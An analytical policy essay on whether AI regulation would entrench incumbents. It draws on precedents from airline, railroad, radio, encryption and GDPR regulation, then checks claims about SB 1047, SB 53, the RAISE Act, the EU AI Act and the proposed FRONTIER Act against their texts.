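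*CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) estimated that some fares were 50 to 100 percent above the unregulated level, yet found that the protected airlines did not earn consistently high profits. John Robson, a former chairman of the Board, explained that two airlines sharing a route had no reason to cut prices, so they competed for passengers by adding flights and improving the food until they had spent the extra revenue. A barrier can therefore cost customers a great deal while doing little for the firms it protects, so low profits don't prove that a barrier is harmless.

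It is harder to say whether this was capture. Most of the big regulated airlines opposed reform, and The White House (1975) told Congress that the system "protects industry interests instead of the public interest". But Congress had instructed the Board to promote the industry, and to encourage competition only as far as sound development required. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the statutes Congress passes as one measure of the public interest. By that measure, the Board was arguably doing its job, and the fault lay in the statute.

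The way regulation ended doesn't fit the theory well either. The Board itself came to recommend reducing its powers, and Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Wallach cites a history in which the industry gave up the fight with surprisingly little resistance. Firms that had captured their regulator should have resisted more.

How closely AI licensing would resemble airline regulation depends on what the licence tests. The CAB asked whether the country needed another airline. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, certified aircraft and pilots as safe, and GAO reported that economic regulation had little effect on safety. A licence that tests whether a model helps people build weapons is closer to the FAA's safety certificate. It would begin to resemble the CAB's if applicants had to show that the market needed another model, or if existing laboratories could object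 that they would lose customers. The Senate's 1977 airline bill had to state that taking revenue from another carrier was not in itself a reason to refuse a route.

### Railroads and Olney's letter

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created the first federal commission to regulate railroads. The act required "reasonable and just" rates but did not let the government set specific ones. Richard Olney's famous remark about the commission's usefulness to the railroads has a somewhat different meaning when read with the rest of his letter.

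Charles Perkins, a railroad president, wanted to abolish the commission. Olney advised him not to try, partly because attacking it as useless might provoke Congress into giving it real power. In the passage that The New York Review of Books printed in 1973, Olney wrote that the courts had already limited the commission's functions. He said the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", although the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and he expected it to lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged.

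Olney wrote the letter on 28 December 1892, when he was a railroad lawyer, some months before he became Attorney General. That article misdates it to 1894, when he held the office. The date matters because an Attorney General's letter would have been evidence of what an official intended to do. Olney was instead making a prediction as a lawyer, and it came only partly true. In 1906 Congress gave the commission the power to set maximum rates, which he had wanted to avoid.

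Historians have also disagreed about why the commission existed. Gabriel Kolko and Paul MacAvoy showed that railroads in the late nineteenth century suffered from rate wars, and that their private price-fixing agreements kept failing because members secretly undercut the agreed prices. On this reading, the shrewder owners wanted the government to enforce the agreements. Bradley and Donway, in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*, reject Kolko's account as bad theory and bad history. Customers who shipped goods by rail had also campaigned for regulation, so the railroads' interest in it doesn't show that they caused it.

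The commission's later history supports the critics better. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking, the railroads' new competitor, under the same commission, which then restricted entry into trucking for more than forty years. People who worry about open-weight models similarly fear that an agency set up to supervise the large firms will end up supervising the cheap substitute. But Olney's letter describes the opposite danger, that a regulator too weak to trouble anyone will quiet the demand for a stronger one. The White House accord of September 2026, which places audits under the companies' own boards, is easier to compare to that weak regulator than a licensing scheme is.

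### Radio in 1927

Writers often conflate two charges of capture in early radio. One is about the Radio Act of 1927, and the other is about a decision the new Federal Radio Commission made that year.

Before the Act, the Commerce Department assigned wavelengths to stations until a federal court ruled in 1926 that it had no authority to do so. Stations then began to interfere with one another. In the Oak Leaves case later that year, an Illinois court protected an established station against a newcomer on a nearby frequency, reasoning that prior use could create a right to a frequency, much as homesteading creates a right to land. Instead of relying on such rights, Congress created a commission to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

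The economist Thomas Hazlett argued in 1990 that this was a bargain in which politicians gained influence over broadcasters and broadcasters gained protection from new stations. Moss and Fein reread the legislative record in *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003) and found a different motive. Lawmakers feared that if frequencies became private property, a few owners would control the most powerful political medium yet invented. Moss and Fein do not deny that broadcasters may have sought an advantage, but they argue that the record gives little reason to doubt what the lawmakers said.

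Hazlett's charge that the commission itself favoured existing stations, by refusing to open more frequencies to broadcasting, has held up less well. David Moss and Jonathan Decker later examined who had supported and opposed the expansion. Engineers expected interference, manufacturers thought new frequencies would make existing sets obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose more of the spectrum. Broadcasters, the supposed beneficiaries of the refusal, were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. According to Wallach, Hazlett had relied heavily on a single magazine. Moss and Carpenter call the evidence for capture in this episode "essentially zero".

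Some writers still make the wider argument. A Cato Institute history describes the Act as the work of politicians and large station owners, and says the owners supplied the phrase "public interest". Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* (2026) reports similar views from historians and economists about the fifty years after 1927. These historians and economists may be right about those decades even if the 1927 decision was made in good faith, since a vague standard can be used for purposes its drafters did not intend.

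Lawmakers regulated radio in 1927 because they feared concentrated private power, which is also a reason people give for wanting open-weight AI models. Critics of regulation tend to overlook this similarity. But two radio stations on one frequency ruin each other's signal, while any number of people can run copies of a model without interfering with each other, so scarcity gives no reason to limit the number of AI developers.

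### Export controls on encryption

For most of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, because officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. These export controls are the closest precedent for controlling a published model, because they also applied to a file that anyone could copy.

In practice, companies could easily export a program only if it used short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, offered Americans a 128-bit version of its browser and foreigners a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days with spare computers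 at French research institutes.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program and won in a federal court, which held that source code is speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls on ordinary commercial products and on published source code.

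US export controls on encryption were not regulatory capture. American software companies lobbied against them for years because foreign customers had good reason to buy elsewhere, but the security agencies overruled the companies. Under the controls, ordinary users abroad got weak encryption by default, and few looked for anything better. How much intelligence this yielded is secret, so outsiders can assess the harms but not the benefits. Some of the harms appeared late. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

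A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Blocking a model's first publication could therefore achieve more than blocking PGP's would have, at least until a foreign laboratory publishes something comparable. Recalling a model after publication would be about as hard as recalling PGP. The PGP precedent applies even less to closed models, because the government can order a company to switch off foreign access, and foreign users would have no copy of the model.

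### What the GDPR did to apps and vendors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It applies to small firms as well as large ones and allows very large fines, so people often cite it as an example of regulation that helps incumbents.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for their 2022 paper, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that half as many new apps entered in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that GDPR lowered the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

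These effects are very large, but the study mostly compares the store before and after the law, so anything else that changed in the same months could account for part of the fall. Counting apps also gives one with ten users the same weight as one with ten million. Janssen and colleagues would answer that nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so a fall in entry means losing some future hits along with the failures. They did not put a value on privacy, and some of the apps that left may have been able to survive only by collecting data without proper consent, in which case their exit was an intended effect of the law.

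Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mainly because the relative shares of Google's and Facebook's services grew.

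Economists usually measure concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. If four vendors have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest vendor leaves and its customers spread across the others in proportion to their shares, those shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent, and the index rises 19 percent, to about 3,580. The loss of a single small competitor can therefore produce a change the size of the one after the GDPR.

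The overall rise also didn't last. By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration were roughly back where they started, except among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. People who cite the 17 percent figure seldom mention this. The figure also doesn't include what visitors gained when fewer companies tracked them. Another study, by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, found that a firm serving online travel sites could no longer observe about 12.5 percent of consumers after the law, which suggests that a fair number of people used their new right to refuse tracking.

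The GDPR is most useful as a guide to AI laws that apply to everyone who uses AI in, say, hiring or lending. It is a weaker guide to a law that applies only to a few frontier developers, because such a law would not cover most of the firms that left the app store.

### Approval before sale

Medical device approval is a closer comparison for pre-release testing of AI models. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) used US approval records for high-risk devices to compare the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device with those that followed. The first company waited 34 percent (7.2 months) longer. Stern estimated the cost of such a delay at more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a device to market, and found that small firms were less likely to go first. Novel technology did not explain most of the extra wait. Approval went faster once the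 agency had published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of the delay came from officials and companies working out what to test.

Stern measured the delay but not the injuries that careful review prevents, so the study cannot show that approval did more harm than good. It does show that waiting for approval can be expensive for a start-up, even if the application is free. A start-up with $10 million that spends $1 million a month can survive for ten months without new money, and a wait of 7.2 months uses up most of that time.

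Small firms can suffer this disadvantage without any lobbying by large ones. Moss and Carpenter cite earlier research on product approval in which large firms do better even though nobody has captured the regulator. An agency that has already reviewed ten models from one laboratory may get through the eleventh quickly because it knows the laboratory's methods, while a newcomer has no such history. In ProMarket, Carpenter describes medical device regulation as a case of weak capture, but he bases the idea of capture on industry pressure to move regulation away from what the law intended, and long waits for pioneers are not evidence of such pressure.

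### What AI rules cost a firm

Estimates of the cost of AI rules vary widely and tend to suit whoever produced them. A study that the European Commission published with its proposed AI Act in 2021 estimated that a quality-management system (a set of internal procedures and records) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from large technology companies, used these figures to argue that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that most of this sum applied only to a firm with no quality-management system.

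Newer figures come mainly from governments. In 2025 California's privacy agency cut its estimate of the first-year cost of a package of rules from about $3.5 billion to about $1.2 billion, after businesses and the governor objected and the agency narrowed the rules. The package covered security audits and risk assessments as well as automated decisions, so only part of the cost concerns AI. In November 2025 the European Commission estimated that simplifying its digital rules, including those on AI, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Commission was promoting the simplification when it made this estimate, as it was promoting the AI Act when it published the 2021 study.

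None of these totals gives the cost per frontier developer, but the effect of a fixed cost is easy to work out. Suppose a testing and reporting rule costs every developer $2 million a year, and lawmakers then exempt firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | 20% | 0% |
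| Mid-sized developer | $400 million | 0.5% | 0% |
| Frontier laboratory | $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the start-up's burden as a share of revenue is 2,000 times the laboratory's. This figure is too high because it assumes equal costs, and a large laboratory has more models to test. But even if the laboratory spent fifty times as much, $100 million a year, that would be only 0.5 percent of its revenue.

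The exemption removes the start-up's burden without adding to the laboratory's costs. A firm that reaches $500 million in revenue takes on a cost of only 0.4 percent of that revenue. Had lawmakers set the threshold at $5 million, the same cost would take 40 percent of a firm's revenue as it crossed, giving it a strong reason to stay small. A high threshold therefore harms competition much less, but the rule would not cover a dangerous model built cheaply by a firm below the threshold.

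Regulation can still burden exempt firms indirectly. A large customer may demand the same tests from every supplier, and a start-up that builds on a laboratory's model has to wait whenever the rules delay the laboratory. A revenue-based exemption also doesn't help an open-weight developer inside a giant company. Meta would exceed any plausible threshold even if it earned nothing from a model it gave away.

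### Concentration and capture

A rise in concentration after a rule takes effect can be good evidence that the rule hurt small competitors, but it is poor evidence of capture, which requires that the industry intended to benefit from the rule and acted to make that happen. In the fixed-cost example, the start-up would fail under the rule without an exemption even if every official were honest and had never met with a company.

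The airline industry shows why market concentration is a poor test for regulatory capture. The CAB is the best American candidate for a captured regulator, but under it the largest airline, United, had only 19.9 percent of the market, by Ascik's figures. Dempsey (2008) reports that the industry became very highly concentrated after Congress removed the controls. Using concentration as the test would therefore wrongly date the capture to after the CAB had closed.

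Companies can also benefit from regulation that their industry opposed. American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, but after the law took effect, Google and Facebook gained ground on smaller vendors for a while.

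## What the laws and bills say, compared with what was said about them

Much of the argument over AI laws is about what they require, which anyone can check by reading them. A fair check compares each claim with the wording on the day it was made, because amendments can make a complaint that was right in June wrong by September. The text doesn't show how strictly officials will enforce a law, though, and an unpassed bill shows only what its sponsors wanted when that version was written.

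### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that passed in August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

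Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

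If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums were $20 million and $60 million. Courts could also award damages.

From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds each year, up or down, with the approval of a nine-member board. One seat would have gone to the open-source community, and members would have been barred from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The agency would have had no power over the dollar thresholds, which followed inflation, so it could not have extended the bill to models that cost less. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

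### Jail, open source and start-ups

Y Combinator, a start-up investor, wrote a letter against the bill that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, perjury means knowingly making a false statement. A developer who honestly but wrongly predicted that a model was safe would have committed no crime, so the claim was false.

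The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the claim more carefully, warning that a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator. This was accurate if "misrepresenting" meant lying, but a worried founder could easily have thought it included honest mistakes. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, and left only civil liability for false statements. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) suggests that this made little difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury.

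Critics also falsely claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech rightly called such a guarantee virtually impossible, but the bill at that time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The claim still had a larger effect than the previous one, because legislators changed the requirement to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Brookings thinks the change probably made the bill less demanding, but also easier for courts to interpret.

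The claim that SB 1047 would end open source had a stronger basis. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines. Before Li came out against the bill, Wiener had told Y Combinator and a16z that a June amendment made it "crystal clear" that the requirement stopped once a model left its developer's possession. The amendment, dated 20 June, was less clear than that. It covered modified and unmodified copies only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it also applied the requirement to "a covered model" with no such limit. Li's reading was possible, although it went against Wiener's stated intention. In August legislators added the same limit to "a covered model".

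Even then, the bill put more legal risk on open-weight developers than on closed ones. A developer's tests had to consider what would happen if someone removed the model's safeguards. Brookings notes that a committed person could do that to the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it careless to publish a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, even if the original reliably refused to help. The bill could have stopped such a release, but it would not have applied to any open-weight model then available, since none had reached 10^26 operations. The a16z claim, quoted in Fortune (2024), that the bill would "stifle open-source AI" was far too broad.

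Critics also exaggerated the burden on start-ups. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting a covered model would have had no duties under the final bill, which set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Earlier drafts gave critics better grounds for concern. The first set its threshold by computing power alone, which keeps getting cheaper, and under the May version a company could alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The fine-tuning threshold came only in August, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin, who was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, presents the threshold as further protection for open source.

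The better argument about start-ups was that the bill could hurt ones it did not cover. Many of them build on models that larger firms release for free. If fear of liability had led Meta to keep its next model closed, those start-ups could not have built on it, even though the bill placed no duties on them. It is impossible to tell from the bill's text whether Meta would have done so.

Supporters also misdescribed the bill. Wiener's July letter assured start-ups that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety work and a catastrophe followed. But Brookings reports that the bill at that point allowed suits over negligent practices before any harm had occurred. The August amendments brought the bill closer to his description.

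Anthropic had asked for that amendment. It had also objected to a planned Frontier Model Division that would issue detailed guidance, and legislators dropped the division. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company was still concerned about the power to set binding rules for auditors, which had moved to another agency. But Anthropic persuaded legislators to weaken the enforcement of a bill that would have regulated it, and Brookings judges the loss of protection significant. This looks more like corrosive capture than a barrier against competitors, but it isn't proof, because legislators may simply have agreed with Anthropic that rigid rules were premature.

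In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the bill would burden small developers.

### The laws that passed in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener followed with a milder bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said the bill turned companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

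SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A state department can recommend new thresholds, but only the legislature can adopt them.

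The law has no exemption for open weights, but open-weight developers have little reason to want one, because the law has no shutdown requirement and doesn't forbid the release of a risky model. The concern that regulation will be too weak has more support. Each company writes the framework it has to follow, and can make compliance easier by keeping its commitments vague. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

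New York's RAISE Act became weaker between passage and signature. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording modelled on SB 53. The new wording dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and created an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how it will affect developers.

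### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many more models. Since August 2025, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents.

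Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

The Act exempts open-source developers from only some of its requirements, although people sometimes say simply that it exempts open source. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so it doesn't cover the most capable open-weight models.

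The licence also has to be open. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or restrict companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama models do not qualify, even though most people can use them freely. Someone who modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

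The choice of compute threshold greatly affects which open-weight models a rule applies to. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half of California's threshold for any coverage. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold, although the model was among the best open-weight models of its time.

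The Commission can deal with such cases by designating a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of its users. It can also raise or lower the computing threshold. European officials therefore have far more discretion than Californian officials over which developers have duties.

### What open-model developers did afterwards

Developers kept publishing open-weight models after the EU's duties began on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss, three days later. In September a group of Swiss universities released Apertus, which they had designed to meet the Act's transparency rules. The French company Mistral, which had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, published Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence in December.

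Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the code of practice, complaining of legal uncertainty. It also withheld rights to its Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU, which was a loss for European developers. But Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and it had begun withholding such models in 2024 during a dispute largely about privacy law. It is hard to tell how much of this loss the AI Act caused.

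Open-weight models also kept improving after SB 53 took effect, and by September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the best of them were only a few months behind the leading closed American models. This is good evidence against the claim that any frontier AI law ends open source, but weak evidence about the effects of stricter laws. SB 53 requires little more than documents from open-weight developers, and many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories that California can't easily regulate.

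| Law or bill | Which developers it covers | Maximum fines | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | No shutdown duty for copies outside the developer's control; no release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | Same reporting duties as closed models |
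| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Same reporting duties as closed models |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Partial exemption, lost at systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Training above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | No exemption and no ban |

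### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, soon after a White House executive order on AI security, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it "a giveaway to the AI industry". The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and introduced its rules for frontier developers on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

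The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The dollar amounts are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
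| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

Calling this a licensing scheme can give the wrong impression, because assessors need a licence but developers don't need permission to train or release a model. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and pay a fee before it operates a frontier model, but the text gives officials no power to refuse the filing. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day.

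One opponent objected that the regulator could move the thresholds, which is half right. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise them but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to smaller developers. The opposite danger is that the largest companies could persuade the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds. If the top tier's revenue threshold rose from $5 billion to $50 billion, a laboratory with revenue of $30 billion over three years would no longer need an assessor. The Under Secretary would first have to go through a public rulemaking, so the change would be harder to make quietly.

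The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no dollar threshold, so more developers could also enter it as computing costs fall, without any official action. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price falls by 30 percent a year. After four years it would cost $24 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. SB 1047 would have exempted that start-up because of the bill's $100 million cost threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require it to publish reports and disclose incidents, and it could face a fine of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

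The bill's wording on fine-tuning should be clearer. The bill counts both the original training run and later modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A hobbyist who spends $500 fine-tuning an open-weight model that its developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has therefore done some training on a model above the threshold. The natural reading is that only the original developer used enough computing power to count, but the bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's $10 million cutoff to confirm this. Open-source developers would have good reason to ask for one.

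More generally, the bill treats publishing model weights as an ordinary choice that comes with paperwork. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, whose results the developer would have to publish. The security rules apply to "nonpublic" weights, which implies that some weights will be public. The bill does not require developers to be able to recall a model.

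### The licensed assessors

An assessor would judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

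This standard depends heavily on the assessor's judgment. Suppose a model offers benefits worth $20 billion and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the disaster is below 2 percent. An assessor who estimates 1 percent would approve the company's precautions, and one who estimates 3 percent would not. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to say which assessor is right.

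The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those in the White House accord. An assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. It loses its licence if its independence is compromised. For the yearly audits of large developers, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result.

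But the developer still chooses its assessor, and an assessor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the bill revokes the licences of assessors that approve inadequate precautions and has Congress's audit office report each year on whether assessors are independent. But it also protects assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct, which weakens these safeguards. And it adds no waiting period before the officials who license assessors can take jobs in the industry, which is the channel of influence that Laffont and Tirole warn about in their theory.

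An assessor's criticism would not automatically stop a model. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether this is enough. The text sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, though the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

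### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an assessor. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". That definition is loose, because a foreseeable risk of a distant disaster is arguably present today.

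A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A court can review whether the decision was lawful only after the Secretary issues a final order, although it can hear constitutional claims at any time. A company could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the danger was real. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time. Anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to 10 years in prison. The claim about jail, which was false of SB 1047, would therefore be true here, but only for defying an order.

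These powers would have limited effect on open weights that have already been released. An order against a model also covers modified versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who has already downloaded the weights is in none of these groups. The order could therefore stop only a future release or further copies from the developer.

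The bill would also restrain the government. Emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted a model for that reason in any other way, so a company in Anthropic's position could challenge an improvised demand like the one over Mythos. The company might still prefer to keep the government's goodwill, and officials could avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

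### State laws and an unfinished bill

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", this ban is meant to cover existing state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as its targets. The ban had no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft, but it covered fewer subjects.

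This would have been only partly a giveaway to large developers. The federal bill's requirements for audits and assessors are stricter than anything in SB 53, so developers would have exchanged a weak state law for a stronger federal one. But they would also have gained protection from any laws the states passed later.

That protection may not survive. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would keep stronger state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress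 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. The FRONTIER Act's final form is hard to predict, given that SB 1047 lost its new regulator, its perjury penalty and much of its early enforcement in a single month.

### Bills on exports, China and superintelligence

Warnings about open weights fit some lesser-known bills better. The ENFORCE Act, which Representative Michael McCaul introduced in May 2024, would have let the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain AI systems. It covered systems that could seriously threaten national security, including those that could foreseeably be modified to do so. It had no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it left officials to write the detailed definition. Putting weights on a public website makes them available abroad, so officials could have treated publication as an export. Wilful violations of export-control law carry up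 to 20 years in prison.

Critics were therefore right that the ENFORCE Act could apply to open weights, but the bill would not have restricted any model by itself. A House committee approved it by 43 votes to 3, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Officials' use of similar powers suggests some restraint. That same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The next administration dropped the rule in May.

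Senator Josh Hawley's bill on Chinese AI, introduced later that month, is broader still. It would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, and exporting American AI technology to China. It sets no threshold and makes no exception for published models. Critics said that Americans could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek's weights. The text doesn't mention downloads, but a prosecutor could plausibly argue that a download is an import, so the critics' interpretation is reasonable. A prosecutor could also argue that an American laboratory is exporting AI technology when it publishes weights that people in China can download. The bill has not become law.

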